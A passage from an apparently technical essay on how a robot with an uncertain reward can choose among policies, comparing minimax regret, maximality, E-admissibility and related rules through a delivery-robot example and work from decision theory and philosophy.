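With a prior over the rewards, the choice still depends on their units. As we saw, a designer who gives the two end rewards equal probability would choose P3. Under the same prior, multiplying the reward at θ = 0.70 by less than 0.4 would change the choice to P2, and multiplying it by more than 11.6 would change it to P1. Expected value, like minimax regret, needs a common unit but no common zero point. In Halpern and Leung's weighted regret, halving a reward's weight has the same effect as halving all its values, so a weight meant to express doubt about a reward can also cancel or exaggerate a difference in scale.

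### Fixing the zero point with a reference policy

One way to give the rewards a common zero point is to subtract a reference policy's value under each reward. Skalse and Abate describe a form of shaping that does this, using the reference policy's value in each state as the potential. The worst-case value rule then picks the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the reference.

The choice of reference can decide the outcome. If the reference is P4, the rule picks P5, which gains at least 0.05. If the reference is P6, the rule picks P1, which gains at least 0.02. If the reference is P1, P2, P3 or P5, the rule picks the reference itself, because these four are maximal. This may suit a designer who has a good reason to favour some policy, such as one already in service, but a designer without such a reason has mostly decided the answer by choosing the reference.

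This remedy helps interval dominance more. With P1 as the reference, P1's value is always zero and P6's is always negative, so the rule rejects P6, which it kept before. With P5 as the reference, it rejects P4. If we run interval dominance once with each policy on the menu as the reference, it rejects exactly the policies that maximality rejects, and its results no longer depend on scale.

Another way to set the zero point is to pick a standard representative of each group of equivalent rewards. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this when training agents for the worst case, because a search for the worst reward can waste computation on rewards that rank all policies identically. Their example is a choice between two actions whose rewards r₁ and r₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Only the difference r₁ − r₂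 matters for ranking policies, so they consider replacing the pair (r₁, r₂) with (r₁ − r₂, 0), or with two numbers that have the same difference and average zero.

Suppose the task ends after this one choice. With the original rewards, every policy has a worst-case value of 0, so the worst-case value rule ranks them all equally. With the first replacement, the second action guarantees 0 while the first could earn −1, so the rule picks the second action. With the second replacement, either action could earn −1/2, while a fair coin toss between them guarantees an expected reward of 0, so the rule picks the coin toss. Minimax regret picks the coin toss in all three versions.

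Liu and colleagues prove that using standard representatives preserves every policy's worst-case value, but they assume that the starting state has a potential of zero, which means that shaping doesn't change any policy's value. This assumption is reasonable if the original rewards had a meaningful zero point, but it can't create one if they didn't.

### Equal ranges, equal variances and moral theories

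Philosophers face the same problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. One theory might put great weight on promises and another only on welfare, and there is no obvious common unit for comparing a wrong under one with a wrong under the other. The abstract of *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes comparing theories as formally analogous to comparing utility between people. Unlike the robot, which has no probabilities over its rewards, the person usually has some degree of belief in each theory. But the robot still needs a common unit to compare regrets.

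A simple proposal gives every theory, or every reward, the same range. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* defines max-min normalisation, which sets the best available option to 1 and the worst to 0. On the robot's shortlist, the gap between the best and worst values is 1.948 at θ = 0.28 and 1.60 at θ = 0.70. After dividing by these ranges, the maximum regret is 0.28 for P5 and 0.31 for P3, so minimax regret still picks P5.

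But the choice now depends on the worst policies as well as the best. Suppose we add a policy worth 0.50 at θ = 0.28 and 2.00 at θ = 0.70. P1, P3 and P5 all beat it under every reward, so the robot has no reason to choose it. Yet adding it widens the range at θ = 0.28 to 2.38, which lowers P3's maximum regret to 0.25 while P5's stays at 0.28, so the choice switches to P3. Under ordinary minimax regret, adding this policy would not change the choice, because it is never the best one available.

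*Statistical normalization methods* argues against the statistical methods that others had proposed and recommends giving every theory the same variance. It claims that this most plausibly gives each theory "equal say". Variance depends on all the options, not only the two extremes, so one very bad policy has less influence. For the robot, equalising the variances leaves the choice at P5, both on the original shortlist and after we add the bad policy. However, if we list the bad policy twice, the choice switches to P3. To use variance, a designer must decide how to count similar policies, and there is no obvious way to do this in a decision process with infinitely many randomised policies.

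Some difficulties may affect any such method. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences, and does not let one theory decide everything, depends on irrelevant alternatives and can be manipulated by lying. Lying is a problem for robots too if the candidate rewards come from different stakeholders, who could exaggerate their preferences to gain influence. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation and several other approaches that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

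A more basic objection is that giving rewards equal ranges or variances assumes their stakes are equal. Suppose a parcel contains either ordinary stationery or fragile medical samples. The worst policy would delay the owner by a few minutes if the parcel contains stationery, but would ruin the samples if it contains those. Equalising the ranges treats the delay as being as bad as losing the samples. The designer knows this is false, so a normalisation meant to be neutral discards useful information.

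Normalising is easier to defend when the designer knows nothing about the stakes. Leaving the rewards as they are isn't neutral either, since a reward could then dominate the choice just because someone wrote it in large numbers. But "equal say" is a principle of fairness between theories or people, and it's unclear why it should apply to a robot's guesses about one owner's wishes. The owner has no reason to want each guess to have the same influence.

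### Finding out the scale, and how precisely it matters

A robot's designer has an advantage over the moral philosopher, because the designer can ask the owner more questions, such as how to rank runs that differ in cost as well as in speed and gentleness. If we fix the weight on a euro at 1, each answer limits the other two weights, and regret is measured in euros, a unit the owner understands. This assumes that a euro matters equally under every candidate reward, which is plausible for small sums.

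Response times offer indirect evidence of how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model of decision-making in which people answer faster when the difference in utility between the options is larger. But some people generally answer faster than others, and a designer would need to separate that from the strength of their preferences.

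A rough estimate of the relative scale of two rewards is often enough. Suppose the designer is unsure what factor should multiply the reward at θ = 0.70, relative to the one at θ = 0.28. Minimax regret picks P2 for factors below about 0.33, P5 from there to 1.33, P3 from 1.33 to 17.6, and P1 above that. A designer confident that the factor is between 0.5 and 1.2 can therefore use the rule, since it picks P5 throughout that range. But if the designer can't rule out 0.1 or 20, they have no basis for preferring the rule's choice to any other maximal policy on the shortlist.

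The worst-case value rule requires approximately the right relative zero point as well as the right units. Adding more than 1.15 to every value at θ = 0.70 changes its choice from P5 to P2, and subtracting more than 0.07 changes it to P3. With γ = 0.9, a shift of 0.07 in value corresponds to only 0.007 of reward per step. Interval dominance is also sensitive to the zero point, since it rejects P4 only when the shift is between −0.05 and 1.10. These two rules suit tasks where zero has a clear meaning under every reward, such as breaking even financially.

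A designer who already has a reward set can apply maximality and E-admissibility without a common scale, but may need one to build the set from evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* accepts a reward only if, under that reward, each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated limit. To give these limits a definite size, the paper requires each reward's values to be non-negative and sum to 1, and it notes that any other scale would require different limits. If a designer sets a limit of 0.1 without considering the unit, the set may exclude the true reward, and neither rule can correct that mistake.

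## Keeping to a rule as the task unfolds

So far, the delivery robot has chosen a policy once and then run it. Many agents plan again as they go, applying the same rule to the options they still have. If the agent has learned nothing new, we might expect the rule to permit the rest of any plan it permitted at the start. Maximality and E-admissibility do this under mild conditions. Interval dominance, minimax regret and the worst-case value rule can rule out the rest of a plan they permitted earlier, so an agent that re-applies one of them can drop a plan just because time has passed.

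### Bellman's principle with an unknown reward

When the reward is known, planners rely on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. If the best path from a to c goes through b, then the part from b to c is the best path between those two points, since a better one would improve the whole path. A planner can therefore work backwards from the end of the task and keep only the best continuation from each state.

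De Cooman and Troffaes (2005), in *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, extend this method to gains (rewards) that depend on an unknown state of the world. In their model, each move has a certain outcome and gains add up along a path. Working backwards finds exactly the plans that a rule permits if the rule meets two conditions:

- Principle of optimality: if the rule permits a plan at the start, it also permits the rest of that plan from every later point along it.
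- Insensitivity: deleting plans that the rule rejects does not change which plans it permits.

The method requires insensitivity because it works backwards, discarding some plans before the final comparison. This requirement is easy to overlook because insensitivity holds automatically when the reward is known.

Maximality meets the principle of optimality because a shared past cancels. Suppose a plan has visitation frequencies u up to some point, and the agent can then continue with v or w. Under any reward r,

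r·(u + v) − r·(u + w) = r·(v − w).

If continuation v beats continuation w under every reward, then u followed by v beats u followed by w under every reward. So if maximality rejects w midway, it already rejected the plan u followed by w at the start.

Maximality satisfies insensitivity on finite menus. If a plan is rejected, some other plan beats it under every reward. If that plan is rejected too, a third plan beats both, because "beats under every reward" is transitive. No plan beats itself, so this chain can't loop and must end at a permitted plan that beats the first one. That permitted plan stays on the menu when other rejected plans are deleted, so the first plan stays rejected. De Cooman and Troffaes prove the same for infinite menus that are compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

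E-admissibility inherits both properties from ordinary planning. If a plan is best under some reward r in the set, then by Bellman's principle the rest of the plan is also best under r. Deleting plans that are not best under any reward in the set doesn't change which plan is best under each reward.

The argument about a shared past also works when moves have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a policy reaches state s at time t with positive probability q, and another continuation from s is worth at least m more under every reward. Switching to that continuation raises the policy's value at the start by at least γ^t·q·m. But the argument requires the modified policy to be on the menu. A shortlist of whole policies may leave it out, because the better continuation might belong to a policy that does badly elsewhere. For decision trees with uncertain probabilities, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) show in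 *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* that working backwards succeeds for maximality and E-admissibility but not for interval dominance or the worst-case value rule.

An investment problem from de Cooman and Troffaes illustrates the method. An investor can put money into company 0, then into company 1, and leave the rest idle. One unit becomes 1 + g₀ + ε in company 0, 1 + g₁ + ε in company 1, and between 0.85 and 0.95 if left idle. The investor knows only that g₀ is between 0 and 0.3, g₁ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and ε, which reflects the whole economy, is between −0.1 and 0.2.

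We work backwards, starting with the money left after the investment in company 0. A unit invested in company 1 ends up worth at least 1 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.95 = 0.05 more than an idle unit, so the investor should leave nothing idle. When we compare the two companies, ε cancels and g₀ − g₁ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, so maximality permits every split. Interval dominance would permit leaving up to 10/11 of the money idle, because the remaining 1/11 might do well enough in company 0 to bring the total back to 1, the most that any plan guarantees.

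### Plans that become permissible too late

The principle of optimality holds in only one direction. A plan permitted at the start stays permitted as the task unfolds, but a continuation that was not part of any permitted plan can become permitted partway through.

Suppose the robot's first move either commits it to P5 or leaves it a later choice between P2 and P4. At the start, maximality and E-admissibility both permit P5 and P2 and reject P4, which P5 beats under every reward. If the robot sets out to run P2, its first move rules out P5. P2 is better than P4 at θ = 0.28 (2.88 against 2.30) but slightly worse at θ = 0.70 (1.20 against 1.25), so both rules now permit P4. If the robot forgets its plan and picks P4, it earns less than it would have with P5, whichever reward is correct.

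Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, call a rule subtree perfect if this never happens, so that the continuations it permits midway are exactly those of the plans it permitted at the start. They prove that a subtree perfect rule must give a complete ranking of the options, which maximality and E-admissibility do not. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012), which considers imprecise utilities as well as imprecise probabilities, finds that almost no rule except maximising expected utility is subtree perfect in general, although others can be if the decision tree or the rule has a special structure.

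A simple remedy for maximality and E-admissibility is for the robot to remember which plans its rule permitted at the start and choose only among their continuations. At least one continuation remains as long as the robot has followed a permitted plan so far.

### Plans that the rule later rejects

The other three rules have a more serious problem, because re-applying one of them partway through the task can require the agent to abandon a plan that the same rule earlier selected or permitted.

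| Rule | Principle of optimality | Insensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximality | Holds | Holds |
| E-admissibility | Holds | Holds |
| Interval dominance | Can fail | Holds |
| Worst-case value rule | Can fail | Holds |
| Minimax regret | Can fail | Can fail |

De Cooman and Troffaes give a two-step example for the worst-case value rule. A step written (2, 0) earns 2 under one candidate reward and 0 under the other. The agent's first step earns (2, 0), and it then chooses between (0, −1) and (−2, 0). The totals are (2, −1) and (0, 0), so at the start the agent plans to choose (−2, 0), which guarantees a total of 0. After the first step, the agent applies the rule only to the remaining rewards. The planned step could lose 2 and the other could lose only 1, so the agent switches and may finish with a total of −1.

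The planned step was a hedge, since it loses 2 only under the reward that made the first step worth 2. The agent could keep to its plan by tracking what it has earned under each candidate reward and comparing totals. This is enough when every move has a certain outcome, but it can fail when outcomes depend on chance, because a plan can also hedge between branches, and an agent that has reached one branch no longer counts what it would have earned in the others.

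For interval dominance, suppose the first step again earns (2, 0), but the agent then chooses between (0, 0) and (−1, −1). The totals are (2, 0) and (1, −1). The second plan is worse by 1 under every reward, but interval dominance permits both plans at the start because the first total could be as low as 0 and the second as high as 1. After the first step, the remaining rewards are exactly 0 and −1, so the rule rejects the second plan. Re-applying the rule improves the choice here because the comparison no longer includes the uncertain reward from the first step.

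This example also comes from de Cooman and Troffaes, but their definition of interval dominance adds a filter that removes any plan Pareto dominated by another. They mistakenly state that (2, 0) does not Pareto dominate (1, −1). The filter would remove (1, −1) at the start, so the example works only for the rule without the filter. If the agent knows only that the reward lies in a set, adding the filter makes the rule identical to Pareto dominance. Shared past rewards then cancel, and the problem disappears.

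Minimax regret can make the robot change its plan partway through a task, because its choice between P5 and P3 depends on whether P2 is available. Suppose the robot can run P2, P3 or P5, and a junction early in the route separates P2 from the other two. At the start, the robot plans P5, because its maximum regret is 0.53 and P3's is 0.60. Once the robot passes the junction, P2 is no longer available, and maximum regret falls to 0.07 for P3 and 0.35 for P5. The rule now picks P3, even though the robot has learned nothing more about the owner.

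Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, prove that such reversals can't happen if the agent learns nothing new and keeps measuring regret against its original menu, including options it has given up. With P2 still in the comparison, the regrets remain 0.53 and 0.60, and the robot keeps to P5.

They also explain why a rule that considers only the options ahead cannot work. A second robot that never had P2 would plan P3 from the start, and after the junction it would face the same options as the first robot. The rule must give both robots the same answer, so one of them has to break its plan.

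Consequentialists object that an option the agent can no longer take should not affect what it does next. This is the earlier complaint about irrelevant alternatives. It also counts against the original plan, because the robot was never going to run P2.

### One reward throughout, or a new one at each step

As we saw with minimax regret, planning state by state can let an imagined adversary draw a new reward from the set at every step, although the owner has only one. This assumption makes dynamic programming easy for the worst-case value rule, because the planner can handle each step separately. If low(s, a) is the lowest reward that any member of the set gives to action a in state s, the value of each state is

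V(s) = maxₐ [low(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

This is ordinary planning with the lowest possible reward at every step. In the earlier example, the agent would now value the plan ending in (−2, 0) at 0 − 2 = −2 and the plan ending in (0, −1) at 0 − 1 = −1. It would choose (0, −1) at the start and again midway. Its choices are consistent, but they guarantee only −1, even though another plan guarantees 0.

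Pessimism can accumulate over a task if the robot assumes the worst reward separately at each step. Suppose θ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot makes ten deliveries without discounting. A fast delivery earns θ, a gentle one earns 1 − θ, and a standard one earns 0.4. Alternating between fast and gentle deliveries earns exactly 5 for every fixed θ. If an adversary can change θ each time, every fast or gentle delivery could earn as little as 0.25, so alternating guarantees only 2.5. A robot that plans for this adversary therefore makes ten standard deliveries and earns 4, which is 1 less than alternating would have earned under any reward the owner might have.

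In some reward sets, the difference doesn't matter. De Cooman and Troffaes prove that the principle of optimality holds for the worst-case value rule when each step's gain depends on its own separate unknown and the lowest expected gains add up. They add that this seems to be an unstated assumption in most work on worst-case planning by dynamic programming. The same result holds for a box of rewards, where each r(s, a) has its own separate limits. Visitation frequencies are never negative, so setting every entry to its lower limit gives the worst reward for every policy, and the adversary gains nothing by changing it. The difference does matter when the possible values of one entry depend on the others, as they generally do when the reward set comes from comparisons between trajectories.

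For minimax regret, Rigter and colleagues bound how much a redrawn reward can exaggerate a policy's maximum regret. When the transitions are known, their bound is

H(δ_C + 2δ_V),

where H is a limit on the expected number of steps, δ_C is the largest difference between two candidates in the cost of any action, and δ_V is the largest difference in the best achievable value from any state. Longer tasks usually also allow larger differences in value, so the bound can grow with the square of the task's length. It is most useful for short tasks with similar candidate rewards.

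### When free information is unwelcome

An agent with a single prior never has to avoid free information, because it can ignore whatever it learns. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argues that an agent using the worst-case value rule sometimes does have to avoid it. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) adapts his example, which involves bets on an event with an uncertain probability. The example with three kinds of delivery shows that the same problem arises when the rewards are uncertain.

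Suppose someone tosses a fair coin unrelated to the owner's wishes. The robot could plan in advance to deliver fast on heads and gently on tails, which has an expected value of 0.5 for every θ. But if it sees heads and applies the worst-case value rule again, a fast or gentle delivery could be worth only 0.25, so it chooses a standard delivery, which is worth 0.4. The same happens after tails. A robot that expects to re-apply its rule would give up as much as 0.10 in value to commit to the plan before seeing the coin, even though the coin carries no information about the reward.

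Kikuti and colleagues price the corresponding bets at 0.40 in advance and 0.35 after seeing the coin. With a fair coin, betting in advance guarantees 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 and waiting guarantees 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, so the agent pays more to avoid seeing the coin. When they let the probability of heads be anything from 0.4 to 0.5, the combined bets guarantee only 0.45 before the price, and both choices guarantee 0.05 after it.

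Letting the robot toss its own coin helps only if it acts on the result without reconsidering. A toss between fast and gentle delivery is worth 0.5. Once the coin has landed, the chosen delivery could be worth only 0.25, while another toss would be worth 0.5, so a robot that re-solved the problem after every toss would keep tossing.

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace this inconsistency to a confusion between two games. In one, an opponent chooses from the set before the agent makes its observation, and in the other the opponent chooses afterwards. The plan made in advance is right for the first game, and re-applying the rule is right for the second, where the opponent can choose a low θ after heads and a high θ after tails. The robot that switches to a standard delivery is guarding against this second kind of opponent, but its owner's wishes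 are fixed and can't depend on the coin.

The two games give the same answer if the set is rectangular, a condition due to the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Roughly, a set is rectangular if it contains every combination of what its members imply after each possible observation. To make the robot's set rectangular, we would have to let θ differ between heads and tails. The robot would then choose the standard delivery from the start, but it would be consistent only because we had added rewards that the owner could not have.

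An observation can leave an agent worse off by widening the set of probabilities it considers possible, an effect called dilation. In another example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent must predict Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3, and can first observe X, whose relation to Y is completely unknown. Without X, the agent predicts 1 and is wrong a third of the time. After seeing either value of X, it can no longer rule out any probability for Y, so its best worst-case choice is to guess by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. A reliable answer about the reward can't widen the reward set in this way, because it only removes candidates, though an irrelevant coin can still widen the range of values that a plan might have.

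For the same reason, a free, correct answer from the owner never lowers the value that the worst-case value rule can guarantee. The robot can still run the policy it would have chosen without the answer, and that policy's lowest value over the remaining rewards is at least as high as before. A robot following the rule may still refuse to give up anything for the answer, as it did with the box of cupcakes.

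### Committing or re-solving

Halpern and Leung's procrastination example shows how re-solving can lead to a worse result. A student with an exam in two days can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both. The exam may be easy or hard. With numbers that fit their conditions, studying on both days is worth 0 if the exam is easy and 10 if it is hard, playing and then studying is worth 4 either way, and playing on both days is worth 8 if the exam is easy and 1 if it is hard.

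| Plan | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study, study | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, study | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Play, play | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Minimax regret picks playing today and studying tomorrow. If the student compares only the two remaining options tomorrow, studying has a maximum regret of 4 and playing has 3, so the student plays again. Playing on both days has the largest maximum regret of the three plans.

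A student who foresees this can plan around it. Economists call such an agent sophisticated. It works out what it would do later and considers only plans that it would carry out. The student would not follow through on a plan to play today and study tomorrow, and so studies on both days, with a maximum regret of 8. This is better than the 9 that results without foresight, but worse than the 6 available to someone who can commit to a plan.

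Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study sophisticated agents who have probabilities for what they will observe but not for the underlying unknown. The robot is in this position because it knows the transition probabilities but not the reward. Their proposed criteria evaluate each action after the observation and then average over the possible observations. Suppose we apply this to Seidenfeld's coin, using the lowest value after each toss. The plan to deliver fast on heads and gently on tails then scores only 0.25, so the robot chooses the standard delivery, worth 0.4. It will never want to change its mind, but it has given up the guaranteed 0.5.

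Lim and Park also offer a way to check whether a plan made in advance is still credible later. A plan that minimises the worst case is usually also best for some "least favourable" prior, and it remains best for an agent that updates that prior as data arrive. For example, the minimax regret mixture of P2 and P3 is best at θ = 0.4. A robot that acted as if θ were 0.4 would have no reason to leave the mixture, although it would have no reason to prefer it to P2 or P3 either. The designer can then ask whether it makes sense to act as if θ were 0.4, since the robot never had evidence for that value and a different menu could produce another. This check can't be used if the robot can't randomise and runs P5, because P5 is not best for any θ.

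People find it hard to stick to a plan, so Huntley and Troffaes suggest that a complete plan may be acceptable only when the planner can't change it later, for example because someone else carries it out. A deployed robot can be in this position, because a designer computes the policy and software runs it. Rigter and colleagues give another reason to fix the policy in advance for medical decisions and other safety-critical uses, which is that regulators need to examine it before deployment. If the agent re-solves as it goes, regulators would also have to examine the re-solving procedure.

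Committing makes less sense once the agent learns something about the reward. Suppose the robot has committed to P5 but can still switch to P3 when the owner gives the third answer from the earlier example, which raises the lower limit on θ to 0.36. P3 then beats P5 under every remaining reward function, so keeping to P5 would certainly earn less than switching. A plan could specify in advance what to do after each possible answer, but a designer is unlikely to foresee them all. A safer rule is to re-solve when the agent learns more about the reward, and otherwise keep to the plan. Re-solving should compare whole plans, counting the reward already earned under each candidate reward function.

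## When several policies are permitted: picking, defaulting or asking

An agent can run only one policy at a time, even if it re-solves along the way. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility often permit several policies and don't rank them, so a designer needs another way to choose one.

### Wider reward sets permit more policies

A policy that any of these three rules permits for a small reward set is also permitted for every larger set that contains it. The delivery robot's permitted sets therefore grow as its range for θ widens:

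| Range of θ | Interval dominance permits | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits | Minimax regret and worst-case value rule pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | P3 | P3 | P3 | P3 |
| 0.36 to 0.70 | P1, P2, P3, P6 | P1, P2, P3 | P1, P2, P3 | P3 |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | All but P4 | P1, P2, P3, P5 | P1, P2, P3 | P5 |
| 0 to 1 | All six | All six | P1, P2, P3, P6 | P5 |

In the bottom row, the robot knows nothing about how the owner weighs speed against gentleness. Minimax regret and the worst-case value rule still pick P5, as they do in the row above, so an engineer who saw only the chosen policy couldn't tell how little the robot knew. P5's guaranteed value is also the same in both rows, at 2.35, but its maximum regret rises from 0.53 to 1.75. Anyone who uses one of these two rules should therefore record the maximum regret along with the choice.

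Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that some sets are so wide that nearly everything is permitted. In the paper's example, a donor is choosing between a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children and one that distributes bed nets against malaria. Nets save lives, but they may also raise or lower the future population, which could affect economic growth, the environment and the risk of human extinction. These long-run effects could be far larger than the direct ones, and the evidence about them is too thin to support precise probabilities. Mogensen therefore thinks that at least one reasonable probability distribution will favour the wishes, in which case maximality permits both donations. As Mogensen admits, this step rests on intuition, because nobody has a settled theory of how wide such a set should be.

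Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate the case with numbers. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that they run out is 0.3 if the donor funds wishes, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor funds nets. Funding wishes then has an expected value of 6, and funding nets has an expected value between −60 and 15.

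Maximin and minimax regret each return one answer, and here both select wishes. Maximin selects them because their worst-case value is higher. Minimax regret selects them because they fall short of nets by at most 9, while nets could fall short of wishes by 66. But the upper limit of 0.8 is only a guess, and if it were below 0.42, minimax regret would select nets.

E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options when there are only two, but Mogensen points out that E-admissibility may permit fewer when there are more. Under a distribution on which nets do harm by raising the population, a family planning charity might do better than both nets and wishes. If, under every distribution on which wishes do better than nets, some third charity does better still, then wishes are not E-admissible. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable charities exist.

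Kollin and colleagues instead propose "bracketing", which sets aside the effects that the donor is clueless about. The donor can't tell which donation is better for the future, so she ignores the future and funds nets, which are clearly better for the two children taken together. This matches common sense, but bracketing can rank options in a cycle, and one of its two versions can favour an option that is worse in every state of the world.

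Bracketing also doesn't help the robot choose between P1 and P2. P1 is ahead by 4 under the speed reward and P2 by 4 under the gentleness reward, so the robot isn't clueless about either part, but it doesn't know how to weigh them.

### Being undecided is different from being indifferent

An agent is indifferent between two policies if they have the same value under every reward in the set. The agent is undecided between them if one reward in the set favours the first and another favours the second. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni describes the corresponding attitude to probabilities as suspending judgement.

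As we saw with P1 and P2, a small improvement to one policy settles the choice for an indifferent agent but not for an undecided one. P1 would need to gain more than 1.76 under every reward to beat P2 throughout the set, and P2 would need to gain more than 1.60 to beat P1.

A program that scores each policy and records "no preference" as a tie can lose real preferences. Suppose the robot has no preference between P1 and P2, or between P2 and a slightly improved P1. All three policies then get the same score, so the program treats P1 and its improved version as equally good, although the improved version is better under every reward in the set.

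Whether the robot is indifferent or undecided also affects whether it should ask the owner anything. If it is indifferent, no information about the reward can help it choose, but if it is undecided between P1 and P2, learning θ could be worth as much as 1.76.

### Picking arbitrarily or at random

The simplest option is to pick any permitted policy. This is easy to defend if the rule has already used all the evidence, since the agent then has no reason to favour one permitted policy over another. But the permitted policies can carry very different risks. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit P1, which might be worth only 1.12, even though P3 is sure to be worth at least 2.28. Arbitrary picks at successive steps can also add up to an avoidable loss.

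Picking at random doesn't remove the problem. If the robot draws evenly from the four maximal policies, its average value is 2.16 at θ = 0.28 and 2.26 at θ = 0.70. P5 is worth 2.35 under every reward, so it always beats the random draw. Drawing evenly from the three E-admissible policies is worse, with averages of 2.09 and 2.23, and both P3 and P5 beat it under every reward. In both cases, the robot follows a rule that excludes beaten policies, then runs a lottery that maximality would reject if it were an option.

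Choosing at random among policies is safe if they are all best under the same reward. As we saw with mixtures, this is true of P2 and P3 but not of P1 and P2.

### Levi's second stage: take the safest

Levi suggests that an agent with several E-admissible options may use a further criterion to choose among them. The usual one is safety, which here means choosing the policy with the highest minimum value. The E-admissible policies P1, P2 and P3 have minimum values of 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28, so the robot runs P3. P5 has a higher minimum, but the robot has already ruled it out because it isn't E-admissible.

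Levi denies that this is pessimism. By the second stage, the agent has used everything it believes about the probabilities, and it turns to safety as a separate goal. It doesn't conclude that the worst case is likely, or that P3 is better than P1 and P2. The second stage is also optional, and an agent could use a different criterion.

The order of the stages matters. Walley also makes safety an optional second criterion, but applies it to the maximal options. This gives the same result as applying the worst-case value rule to the whole menu, because the option with the highest worst-case value is always maximal. Either way, the robot would run P5. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin require the agent to choose the safest option.

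In Levi's version, the choice between two policies can depend on which others are available. If P2 becomes unavailable, P5 is the best remaining policy for θ up to 0.35, so it becomes E-admissible and replaces P3 as the safest. The robot therefore switches from P3 to P5, even though it wouldn't have run P2. This violates Sen's α, as minimax regret does when it makes the opposite switch. Levi accepts the violation because he holds that an agent without a complete ranking has no reason to choose as if it had one.

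A more serious problem for reward sets is that minimum values depend on how the designer scales the rewards. The second stage picks P3 if the designer makes the weights on speed and gentleness sum to 1, P2 if the designer fixes the weight on gentleness at 1, and P1 if the designer fixes the weight on speed at 1. The second stage hardly narrows the choice, because it can pick any of the three E-admissible policies depending on the scaling.

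Regret works better as a second criterion in this case. Among P1, P2 and P3, P3 has the smallest maximum regret under all three conventions, though only narrowly under the last (2.14 against 2.29 for P2). A large enough change of scale could still change this result, but regret doesn't require the rewards to share a zero point.

### Keeping the status quo

An agent can also keep its current policy until another policy beats it under every reward in the set. This is practical because engineers have seen the current policy run, people have adapted to it, and the agent avoids repeatedly switching between policies it can't rank.

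The weakness of this approach is that the outcome depends on where the agent starts. A robot that starts with P6 will switch to P1, and one that starts with P4 will switch to P5. But a robot that starts with P1 will keep it, even though P1 could fall short of the best policy by 1.76. With a wide reward set, the agent will keep almost any policy it starts with.

Defaulting to an existing policy can lose much of the achievable value. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, the current US heart allocation policy achieved 66% of the best value possible in hindsight, measured by participants' expressed preferences. An optimised policy achieved 95% and did better on nearly every objective. If the current policy was better on even one objective, maximality would have permitted it before participants answered any questions, because that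 objective might have deserved all the weight.

Doing nothing is a common default, and Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues against it with an extreme example. A group of beings faces torture for life. The agent can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect lies between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, because at the bottom of that range acting is slightly worse than doing nothing. Vinding objects that one outlying distribution shouldn't outweigh an otherwise overwhelming case for acting.

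### Counting how much of the set favours each policy

One way to limit the influence of outliers is to look at how much of the set supports each policy. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, compare a set of distributions to a committee of experts, and ask how far the experts' opinions can differ while they still agree that an option is best. They propose two measures:

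- The maximal extent is the largest distance between two distributions under which the option is best.
- The uniform extent is the size of the largest cube of distributions, in a suitable sense, that fits inside the region where the option is best.

In their example, the probability of an event is between 0.3 and 0.8. One option pays 1 if the event happens and another pays 1 if it doesn't. The first is best from 0.5 to 0.8, so its maximal extent is 0.3, and the second is best from 0.3 to 0.5, so its maximal extent is 0.2. Their uniform extents are half as large, 0.15 and 0.1, so both measures are higher for the first option. With more than two states, the measures can rank options differently. A long, thin region has a large maximal extent even if it contains very little of the set, while the uniform extent can rate such a region too low. Jansen and colleagues recommend using both.

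They also measure how close a maximal option is to being E-admissible. For each rival, they take a distribution under which the option does at least as well as that rival, and they measure how far apart these distributions have to be. P5 matches P2 at θ = 0.4125 and P3 at θ = 0.35. These values are only 0.0625 apart, in a range 0.42 wide, so P5 is nearly E-admissible. A designer could choose to tolerate that gap.

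For the robot, P3 is best over 0.27 of the range, P2 over 0.12 and P1 over 0.03, so choosing by maximal extent gives P3. But these lengths depend on how we measure the range.

| Convention | P1's share | P2's share | P3's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights sum to 1 | 8% | 29% | 63% |
| The weight on gentleness is 1 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| The weight on speed is 1 | 3% | 50% | 47% |

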